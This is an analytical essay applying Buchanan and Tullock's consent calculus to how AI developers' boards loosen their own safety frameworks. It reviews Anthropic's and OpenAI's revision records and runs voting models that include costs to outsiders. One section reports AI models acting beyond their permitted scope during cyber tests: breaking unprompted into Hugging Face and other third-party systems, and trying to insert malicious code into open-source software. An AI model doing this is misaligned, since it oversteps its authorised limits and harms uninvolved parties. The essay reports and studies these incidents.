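# The consent calculus when outsiders bear the costs of a loosened safety rule

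## How does the consent calculus choose a voting rule?

When an AI company relaxes one of its own safety rules, its directors vote on the change. Most of the added risk falls on people outside the company, who have no vote. Since 1962 economists have had a method for working out how many votes a decision should need, but its inventors built it for groups in which the people who can get hurt are also the voters.

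A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, and on what the developer does if those safeguards are missing. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Loosening a framework means changing it so that it permits more risk, and tightening it means the reverse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current *Responsible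 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. That is a loosening, whatever the reasons for it. OpenAI made a comparable change in 2025, when it allowed for the possibility of releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

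Insiders are the directors and any executives or trustees who have a vote on such a change. Outsiders are the people who bear risk from the developer's decisions but have no vote on them.

The consent calculus chooses the voting rule with the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), with governments in mind, not companies. The book helped found public choice, the school that applies economic reasoning to politics, and a sixtieth-anniversary review on Econlib gives its main question as whether constitutional democracy has an individualist logic. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person who must pick a decision rule before facing any particular vote. The rule sets k, the number of voters out of N who must agree before a decision takes effect. The person picks once for a whole class of decisions,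 then lives with whatever the group decides under that rule.

### The two costs

The stock example of an external cost is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock define the term more exactly. A person bears an external cost when other people's behaviour makes that person poorer and the law does not treat the loss as the taking of a right, so the victim can neither prevent the action nor claim compensation. The definition covers public as well as private conduct, so a tax that a majority levies on somebody who voted against it also imposes an external cost. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they find it surprising that welfare economists had written so much about the harm that firms and individuals do to bystanders but, as far as they knew, little or nothing about the harm that groups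 do to their outvoted members.

Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach agreement, plus the good decisions a group loses because it never agrees. Buchanan and Tullock count only what arises when two or more people have to agree, so they leave out the effort of making up one's own mind.

Both costs are what a single member of the group expects to bear over the whole run of future decisions. C(k) is the external cost if any k of the N members can act for everybody, and D(k) is the decision cost under the same rule. Both costs are zero when nobody imposes a loss on anybody and nobody has to haggle. Almost no real activity meets those conditions, so the calculus is a search for the least bad rule.

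C(k) is highest at k = 1, where any one member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a town in which any resident can have a street repaired by asking. The town pays from a property tax, whose rate rises automatically to cover the bill. A resident deciding whether to ask compares the benefit of a better street, which may go entirely to that resident, with his or her share of the tax, which is only part of the repair's cost. The request can therefore be worth making even when the repair costs the town more than it is worth. Because every resident can reason this way, the town spends too much on roads, and each resident pays for many repairs that somebody else wanted.

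Under this rule anybody can act, and Buchanan and Tullock distinguish it from a rule that gives the power to a particular person. A single roads commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less than letting anybody act. They add that someone who expected to be the dictator would foresee no external costs. They make little of this remark because they analyze rules under which nobody can say in advance who will decide, but it bears directly on companies whose directors already know that they will decide.

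C(k) falls as k rises from one, because each additional consent required stops some proposals that would have gone against a given member. It reaches zero only at k = N, where every member has a veto and nobody has to accept a loss without a payment large enough to win their agreement. This is why Buchanan and Tullock also treat unanimity as a test of compensation.

Any voting rule short of unanimity leaves some external cost, even when collective decision is a great improvement on what came before. The consent calculus illustrates this with an oil field whose many owners all drill into one common pool. An owner with unusually modern equipment has good reason to want a collective limit on drilling, since the other owners take oil from the same pool. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may well choose ones that suit older equipment. The owner with modern equipment is then better off than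 with no limit, but still bears a loss from quotas he voted against and could not block.

D(k), by contrast, rises as more consents are required, and its shape depends on how easily one member can replace another. When a proposal needs only a few consents, a member who asks for exorbitant terms gets nowhere, because the others can turn to somebody else. Near unanimity there is nobody else to turn to, so each member has a monopoly on a consent the group needs and can hold out for the entire gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock think the cost of bargaining, including the loss from agreements never reached, might then approach infinity in a group of any real size.

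Agreement is hard to reach more because hold-outs cannot be replaced than because many people must agree. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare a group that needs the consent of all its members with a larger group that needs the same number of consents from any of its members. The larger group agrees more easily, because a hold-out knows that the others can recruit someone else instead. Two other observations in the chapter matter for company boards. Under any given rule, small groups reach agreement more easily than large ones, so a small group can use a more demanding rule. People who resemble each other also bargain less stubbornly than people who do not, but they have less to fear from one another and so less reason to want a demanding rule. In a deeply divided community, bargaining is difficult and people have much to fear from one another's decisions, so Buchanan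 and Tullock conclude that such a community should decide fewer things collectively.

### The lowest sum

The best rule, k*, is the value of k between 1 and N at which

C(k) + D(k)

is smallest. One can find it by starting at k = 1 and raising the requirement one consent at a time. Each step buys some protection and costs some extra bargaining, and the steps are worth taking as long as the fall in C is larger than the rise in D. If the curves are smooth and the lowest point lies somewhere between the two ends, the slopes there are equal in size and opposite in sign:

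−C′(k*) = D′(k*).

At such a point C(k*) is still above zero, so the person choosing the rule accepts that the group will sometimes act against his or her interests in exchange for belonging to a group that can act at all. If there were no decision costs, D would drop out of the sum and unanimity would always be the best rule. Those costs are the only reason Buchanan and Tullock give for choosing a rule short of unanimity, and they say plainly that such rules do not produce better decisions.

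Before adopting k*, the group should compare its total cost, C(k*) + D(k*), with the cost of leaving the matter to private choice. If private choice costs less, the group should not vote on the matter. A bad enough voting rule can also make collective decision worse than private choice.

Buchanan and Tullock give simple majority no special status. Half the voters plus one would be the best rule as a matter of course only if one of the two curves had a sharp kink exactly at the midpoint. They see no general reason to expect one, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who does. They treat majority rule as one practical expedient among many, and complain that political theorists have given it the place that unanimity should have. The curves also differ from one kind of decision to another, so a sensible group will have several rules. This is what Buchanan and Tullock mean when they say that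 it is rational to have a constitution.

Decisions that can take away rights people already hold, whether over their property or their persons, call for the most demanding rule. For these decisions, C(k) stays high across nearly the whole range and drops only when k comes close to N, since a member who might lose everything is little reassured by the need for a large majority. Decision costs may then hardly affect the choice of rule. People will accept a great deal of bargaining to get something close to a veto, and if they cannot have it, they may prefer that the group have no power over the matter. Some American towns apply the idea to land use, letting a fifth of the neighbouring owners block an exception to the zoning plan.

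A decision to loosen an AI developer's safety framework seems to belong in this class. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats. Buchanan and Tullock's theory, as it stands, does not imply that a board should need a near-unanimous vote before it accepts more of that risk, because their argument protects people by requiring nearly all of those who stand to lose to agree.

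### What the result rests on

C(k) reaches zero at k = N only if everyone who can be harmed is among the N voters. This assumption is implicit in Buchanan and Tullock's definition of the curve, which includes only the expected losses of a group member. A unanimous vote can still do any amount of damage to outsiders, and C includes none of that damage.

*The Costs of Decision-Making* recognises that a group can be too small for its decisions, and uses elementary schooling as an example. How a family educates its children matters most to the family, but also to the neighbours, to the rest of the city and state, and very faintly to families on the other side of the country. The paper's test is to keep adding jurisdictions to the deciding group as long as the spillovers from those left out would cost more than the extra bargaining needed to include them. This is a sensible test for someone who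 is designing a system of government and might end up on either side of any boundary. It gives much less guidance to people who already know that they are inside and that the spillovers run outwards, because keeping the group small saves them bargaining while outsiders bear the cost of the spillovers.

Buchanan and Tullock state the other assumption, role uncertainty, explicitly and at length. It holds that nobody choosing a decision rule knows whether they will later be on the winning or the losing side. Voters in this position expect to win some votes and lose others, so they have no reason to favour a rule that suits one faction, and self-interest leads them to much the same choice as concern for the whole group would. Without role uncertainty, there is no single best k for everyone to agree on, because those who expect to win will want a low k and those who expect to lose will want a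 high one.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock defend the assumption that a rational person will back the generally efficient rule by listing what would have to be true for that person to back a partisan rule instead. The person would have to foresee which issues will come up, predict how some of them will turn out under the generally efficient rule, dislike some of those results, and know of another rule that would give better ones. Buchanan and Tullock admit that these conditions may often hold, so they rely on two more. The person's gain on the favoured issues would have to outweigh their losses on all the others, which is hard to know without being nearly omniscient. Everyone else would also have to agree to the partisan rule, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that the group adopts its rules unanimously. They say openly that they assume unanimity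 to stop an infinite regress, in which each rule for choosing rules would need a further rule behind it.

Neither hurdle looks very high for an AI developer. A director does not need omniscience to see that a lenient rule for loosening safety rules will favour the company when it wants to loosen them. General agreement is not an obstacle either, because the insiders who set the company's voting rules do not need any outsider's consent.

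Buchanan and Tullock saw that their argument fails where people know their roles. They write that it requires no clearly predictable basis for permanent coalitions, and that a group that knows it is dominant would never, on economic grounds alone, choose rules that gave everyone else an equal part. Their analysis therefore "has little relevance for a society that is characterized by a sharp cleavage" into classes, races or religions, if the cleavage is deep enough to make coalitions predictable and one of them has a clear advantage when the rules are made. They had whole societies in mind, and they warn against overstating this limit. Even a very diverse society can meet the requirement as long as people move between its groups, and the calculus breaks down fully only among people who do not effectively form a society. The directors of an AI developer share a society with the strangers their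 decisions put at risk, and a large enough catastrophe would harm the directors too, but the two groups do not switch roles from one vote to the next.

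## Who may loosen an AI developer's safety rules, and who bears the risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a procedure for changing their safety rules. Outsiders have no vote in either procedure, and it is hard to tell whether anyone has a vote in OpenAI's.

Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board of directors approves them. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, but does not need its agreement. Anthropic promises to publish the new text, with a record of what has changed, no later than the day it takes effect. People outside the company could therefore first learn of a loosened rule on the day it takes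 effect.

The policy does not set k, the number of directors who must agree, so the board's ordinary voting rules presumably apply. It requires no supermajority, and the procedure is the same for loosening as for tightening. Read literally, it also gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto over changes in either direction, because they must propose them. A director who wanted a stricter policy would first have to persuade them to propose one. The board could presumably replace a chief executive who refused, but that would be a drastic step.

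The trustees have more power over some decisions made under the policy than over amendments to it, whereas constitutions usually make amendment harder than ordinary decisions. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and the company's reasons for carrying on. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the trustees. But when the case for carrying on depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create (marginal risk), the board and the trustees must both approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto. The board could remove that veto by amending the policy, and to do so it only has to consult the trustees.

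OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own standards for dangerous capabilities. In a second document, published on May 28, OpenAI (2026) explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. When it published that document, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists who may propose a change: the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of OpenAI leaders), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary,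 "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days after the update.

Oversight is weaker than approval. A board committee could object to the change, and executives might find the objection hard to ignore, but the procedure does not require the committee's agreement. The procedure also has no voting rule for the consent calculus to compare.

Most of the people who could propose tighter rules also work under the executives whose plans a safety rule might delay. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Whoever is right, management can reorganise the offices that would have to propose tighter rules.

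| Decision | Who proposes or drafts | Who approves | Who advises or oversees | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust advises | On or before the day the change takes effect |
| Anthropic issues an ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust receive it after approval | On publication, with redactions |
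| Anthropic issues a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal experts | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust | | On publication, with redactions |
| OpenAI changes its *Frontier Governance Framework* | Safety Advisory Group, named officers or executive leadership | No approving body named; the legal department determines which updates the document needs | Board committee and Irish board oversee material changes | Within 30 days after a material change |
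| OpenAI chooses safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Board committee oversees | Usually when the model launches |

The same people decide how much risk is acceptable. In each Risk Report, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk from a model acceptable. It may choose to ask outside experts and "other stakeholders" for help in assessing risks or safeguards, but the amendment procedure doesn't include outside consultation. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its procedures. The reviewer can confirm that the board approved a loosening but can't determine whether the approval was justified.

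Most of Anthropic's own employees are outsiders too, since they bear the risk and have no vote, but they are unusually well informed. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Reports, and any of them can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Loosening a rule without amending it

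The people who apply a safety rule can weaken it without a vote if they read it leniently. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In this respect the officer resembles the single roads commissioner in Buchanan and Tullock's town.

Judgment matters more as models approach the limits that a framework sets. In the February 10, 2026 entry of its public policy log, Anthropic (2026) says it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for models that can automate AI research. It adds that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic handled this doubt cautiously and published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing one for every future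 frontier model that was clearly more capable. The policy required a written case about such risks only once a model had crossed the threshold, so a company with the same policy and no such commitment would not have had to write a report.

OpenAI had to interpret a stricter rule. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* said that if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached that level. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped many tasks involving Astra, but continued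 some training and testing of the model that met new security requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the August 7 determination. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level and says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The rule kept OpenAI from doing weeks of work. Whether the company fully obeyed it depends on what counts as halting development and on when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides both.

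### The revision record

Anthropic published six revisions of its policy between March 2025 and May 2026, and Version 3.4 followed in July. The descriptions in the table come from the company's log. The last column is a judgment about the effect of each change.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | Mostly tightened |
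| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the range of thieves whom one security standard must keep out | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do; introduced Risk Reports and published safety goals | Loosened the commitments, tightened the reporting |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Settled the meaning of the AI research threshold; confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Clarified |
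| 3.2, late April 2026 | Let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changed when Anthropic reports on individual models | Unclear |

Anthropic called Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy a minor revision, and it changed only a footnote, but it widened an exemption in the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new footnote excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and by all insiders whom a state had compromised. If one of them stole a model and others misused it, most of the victims would have no connection with Anthropic.

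Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy settled a substantive question by clarifying a threshold. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at the point where AI compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said that it had always meant the pace of improvement. Researcher productivity would probably have doubled sooner because, as the company notes in the current policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anyone who had relied on the productivity reading therefore lost some protection. Outsiders have some influence without a vote, since their comments led to the change, but they could comment only once Version 3.0 was in force.

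Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone might leave AI development to careless ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. If they did, a vote by one company's board would have raised the risk from several companies.

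The new weapons threshold in Version 3.3 is meant to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its log. A reader cannot tell from the log whether models will now cross the threshold sooner or later, which is the most important fact about the change for an outsider.

Sometimes a company loosens a rule because it has failed to keep it. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of safety tests three days past its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushed tests are worse, which may well be true. In its current policy, Anthropic partly addresses the temptation to loosen rules it has failed to keep, saying that it will strive not to make its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This statement covers only the goals, which Anthropic does not regard as hard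 commitments, so the rest of the policy could still be loosened for that reason.

OpenAI has revised its *Preparedness Framework* less often, and people disagree about whether the April 2025 version strengthened or weakened it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described that version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a particular use. Fortune reported that Adler was still glad overall to see the framework updated, and that other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

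The same revision split up a category that OpenAI had called model autonomy. AI self-improvement became its own category, with thresholds and required safeguards. A model's ability to carry out long tasks without direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, moved to a second group that OpenAI studies but sets no such thresholds for. OpenAI's reason was that its understanding of these dangers was not yet mature enough. This part of the revision tightened some rules and loosened others, so a single verdict on the whole document would miss most of the changes.

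In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include no new version, and none seems to have appeared since. Astra therefore went on sale under rules that OpenAI had already said needed broadening.

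### Who bears the risk

The two companies name harms that would fall almost entirely on people outside them. Anthropic is concerned with biological and chemical weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more, and with AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A further threshold covers AI that speeds up research so much that it threatens international security or upsets the global balance of power.

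OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for harm, and they differ between its two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of the biological risks it describes could kill millions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows legal definitions, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial threshold in the company's own standards is therefore at least a hundred times higher than the one it uses for legal compliance. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the gravest dangers would get the most attention, and that it also guards against many harms below that level.

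The largest of these disasters would harm everybody, including directors and executives, but they would probably not be among the victims of an attack that killed 50 people in a distant city.

None of these catastrophes has happened, so the evidence about who gets hurt comes from smaller events. In 2026 OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the break-in happened during internal tests of the models' hacking abilities, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

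Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had not released the model, so Hugging Face did not accept any risk by buying or using it. A stricter rule about releases would not have prevented the breach either. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, applies mainly to models deployed outside the company, and to internal models only in some cases.

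OpenAI's staff decided how to run the test and misjudged the danger, and some of the harm from the breach fell on a company that had no part in the decision. The breach did not result from a loosened rule, however. There is no sign that OpenAI amended its framework to allow the test, and the damage was presumably far below the threshold for severe harm in either document.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing, Axios reported. Meta disclosed in early August that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded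 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. One was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which could have affected anyone who used the software. Most of the 19 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI reported in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of the paused training. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. These burdens stem from both the breach and the discovery of Astra's abilities, and OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

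The same account does not estimate what the breach cost Hugging Face or mention compensation. Hugging Face may still have a legal remedy, because breaking into someone else's computers is generally unlawful, but courts have rarely had to decide who is liable for a break-in that a model carried out unprompted. If Hugging Face can recover its losses from OpenAI, the breach was not an external cost in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, even though Hugging Face could not prevent it. Hugging Face is better placed to seek compensation than most outsiders would be, because it is an established company that knows what happened and who was responsible.

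## Why does wider agreement among insiders fail to protect outsiders?

Anthropic's chief executive and board voted unanimously for the February 2026 loosening of the company's safety policy, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. The change would therefore have passed even under a rule requiring unanimity. In the consent calculus, C was zero because any director who expected to lose by the change could have stopped it, and nobody did. The vote does not show whether people outside the company gained or lost by it.

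### A third cost

Let X(k) be the loss that outsiders can expect from all the decisions insiders make under rule k. Someone who cared equally about everybody would look for the k with the smallest total

C(k) + D(k) + X(k).

Buchanan and Tullock measured C and D for one typical member, so adding X requires first multiplying both by the number of insiders. This raises both curves, but their sum is still lowest at k*.

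Insiders who consult only their own interests choose k* by looking at C and D. Whether k* is also the best rule for everybody depends on the slope of X. With X included, the condition for the lowest point becomes

−C′(k) − X′(k) = D′(k).

If X falls as k rises, the insiders choose a rule that requires too few votes. If X rises with k, they choose one that requires too many. If X does not change with k, they happen to choose the right rule, but X may still be so high that they should not have the power to decide at all.

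When all N directors agree (k = N), C is zero, so the total is D(N) + X(N). X(N) can be large or small, depending on why they agreed.

It helps to split X into two factors,

X(k) = q(k) × h(k),

where q is the expected number of harmful changes that pass and h is the average loss outsiders suffer from each. Requiring more votes will usually reduce q. If directors oppose changes because the changes would hurt outsiders, harmful changes become rarer faster than good ones do, and the extra votes work as a filter. If directors ignore outsiders, q falls only because fewer changes of any kind get through. A reluctant director may also want something for the company, or for a favourite project, and colleagues can then buy that vote with terms that push more of the loss outwards. In that case h rises with k, and X may rise too.

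### Seven directors

Suppose a board of seven votes on proposals to loosen a safety framework. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real company. Good and bad loosenings are equally common. A good one is worth +1 to everyone together, insiders and outsiders alike. A bad one is worth −3, and outsiders bear most of the loss. Each director votes independently and approves with probability p, so the chance that at least k of the seven approve is

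P(k, p) = Σ (7 choose j) pʲ (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 7.

The net value of one good proposal and one bad one is P(k, p) for the good one minus three times P(k, p) for the bad one. This counts the harm from bad changes and the benefit lost when good ones fail, which Buchanan and Tullock would include in D. It leaves out the directors' time.

In the first case, each director on the board approves a good change with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5. These directors are not especially perceptive, since they do no better than chance on bad changes. With four votes required, 97% of good changes and half of bad ones pass, and the pair is worth −0.53. With five, 85% of good changes and 23% of bad ones pass, and the pair is worth 0.17. Six votes is the best rule, with 58% of good changes passing but only 6% of bad ones. Unanimity stops almost every bad change but also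 about four in five good ones, so the value drops to 0.19.

Suppose the directors do not distinguish between the two kinds and approve either with probability 0.7. The pair's net value is then negative at every threshold. It improves from −1.75 at four votes to −0.16 at seven, but only because a unanimous board approves just 8% of proposals of either kind. A flat ban on loosening would be worth zero, which is better than any voting rule the board could adopt. If the directors are keener and approve either kind with probability 0.95, about 70% of proposals pass even under unanimity, and the pair's value there falls to −1.40.

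| Votes needed | Directors tell good from bad | The same, with an outside reviewer | Directors do not distinguish | The same, with an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.53 | 0.57 | −1.75 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.63 | −1.29 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.48 | −0.66 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The two boards differ so much because a bad change does three times as much harm as a good one does good, so a board comes out ahead only if it passes good changes more than three times as often as bad ones. The board that can tell them apart passes good changes 1.9 times as often as bad ones at four votes, 3.8 times at five, 9.2 times at six and 26.8 times at seven. The other board passes both equally often at every threshold, because a supermajority only magnifies whatever difference the directors already make between good and bad changes.

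Even with the better board, a ratio of 26.8 is no longer enough if a bad change causes a loss of 30 instead of 3, and the pair then loses value under unanimity as well. This matters for safety frameworks because they deal with losses far larger than the ordinary gains from releasing a model sooner.

The result in this example depends heavily on the directors voting independently. If all seven always vote as one, the board passes 80% of good changes and 50% of bad ones whatever the value of k, and the pair is worth −0.70. If they vote as one on half of all proposals and independently on the rest, the result is still negative at every threshold, reaching −0.16 at best. Real directors read the same briefing papers and hear the same arguments. In a remark that appears in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained Anthropic's February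 change partly by saying that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced on. If one argument of that kind persuades a whole board, seven votes are hardly better evidence than one.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, gives an extreme case of correlated votes. In ruling Communist parties, members who vote against the party line risk heavy losses, including their careers, and proposals pass almost unanimously. Nguyen points out that only the Central Committee casts these votes, and that unanimity can suit the party without being desirable for society.

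The outside reviewer in the table can stop a change that the board has approved. The reviewer passes 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, regardless of how the directors voted. With the board that does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, simple majority then yields +0.26, which is better than that board could do alone at any threshold. Requiring more votes would do harm, because the extra votes block good and bad changes alike. With the more perceptive board, the review lowers the best threshold from six votes to five. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar substitution in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, where user prices and benefit taxes can stand in for a more demanding voting rule.

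The reviewer has to be fairly good, because one who let through 30% of the bad changes would only bring the undiscriminating board to zero. The reviewer must also judge independently of the board and have the power to refuse. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices. Access helps an evaluator spot a bad change, but a board that does not mind the criticism can still go ahead with it.

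### The price of the last vote

So far, the directors have voted yes or no on each proposal as drafted, but they can also bargain by trading support across proposals, which is called logrolling. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, study how this affects the choice of voting rule. The table uses the payoffs of two projects from one of their examples, which has three voters. The project names and the last column are additions.

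| Project | Director 1 | Director 2 | Director 3 | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a product early | +5 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Shorten the safety tests | −4 | +4 | +3 | −4 |

If two votes are enough, Directors 2 and 3 shorten the tests, the early launch fails, and outsiders lose 4. If the board needs all three votes, Director 1 can block the shorter tests and will ask for the early launch in return. Together, the two projects give the directors +1, +2 and +2, so everyone agrees. C is zero and outsiders lose 8. The extra vote doubles X because Directors 2 and 3 now need Director 1's consent, and they get it by accepting an early launch that harms mostly outsiders.

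This does not always happen. In Charroin and Vanberg's full example, a third project allows Directors 1 and 3 to strike a bargain under majority rule as well, so all three projects pass, including the two that hurt outsiders.

Charroin and Vanberg are concerned with harm to fellow voters. Under majority rule, two members can make a deal that hurts a third, who could block it under unanimity. In Charroin and Vanberg's simulations, majority rule does better when everyone votes sincerely, but unanimity does better once members can trade votes across enough proposals. This is a good argument for unanimity in a committee whose decisions affect only its members, but unanimity does not protect outsiders, who cannot block a deal that harms them.

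Boards may not reach every such bargain. When Charroin and Vanberg had groups of three people vote on three projects in a laboratory, the groups missed many of the available deals. They were less likely to reach deals that harmed others, or complicated ones involving all three voters or all three projects. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, found that people rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule, which led to more costly delay. Both results imply that some harmful packages would fail because the last voter needed would not agree.

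This protection is a by-product of decision costs, so outsiders get less of it from a small, like-minded board, which reaches agreement cheaply.

*Organisational structure, communication and group ethics* (Ellman and Pezanis-Christou, 2007) reports the closest experimental test of how consensus affects an outsider. Two insiders ran an imaginary firm while a third person could only watch. The insiders chose a plan from 0 to 10. Plan 0 gave each of them €5 and cost the outsider €6, while plan 5 gave each insider €2.50 and left the outsider unharmed. In some groups, both insiders had to agree on the plan. In others, one insider chose it alone and the other could only accept it or quit. Quitting left all three with nothing.

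When the insiders could message each other, the outsider lost €4.80 on average under consensus and €2.33 when one insider set the plan. Without messages, the losses were €4.28 and €3.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each arrangement had only 16 groups, and the test doesn't cleanly compare k = 1 with k = 2, because the subordinate could always wreck the plan by quitting. Still, the result counts against the idea that requiring another insider's agreement makes a decision safer for everybody else.

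The bargaining records suggest how requiring consensus can hurt the outsider. Without messages, the insider who opened with the kinder plan usually conceded more than the other. With messages, this drift largely disappeared, but the insiders often became friendly. In six of the thirteen consensus groups that exchanged messages, the insiders spoke as a "we" that excluded the outsider, and all six chose plan 0. *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics* (Ellman and Pezanis-Christou, 2010), a later paper by the same pair, added groups in which the firm averaged the two insiders' proposals. Those groups treated the outsider better than groups that needed consensus, so the harm apparently came more from having to agree than from sharing the decision.

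Sauermann (2014) found something similar in a game where each group decided how much to give to a public good. Groups that used majority rule gave about as much as individuals did, and groups that needed unanimity gave significantly less.

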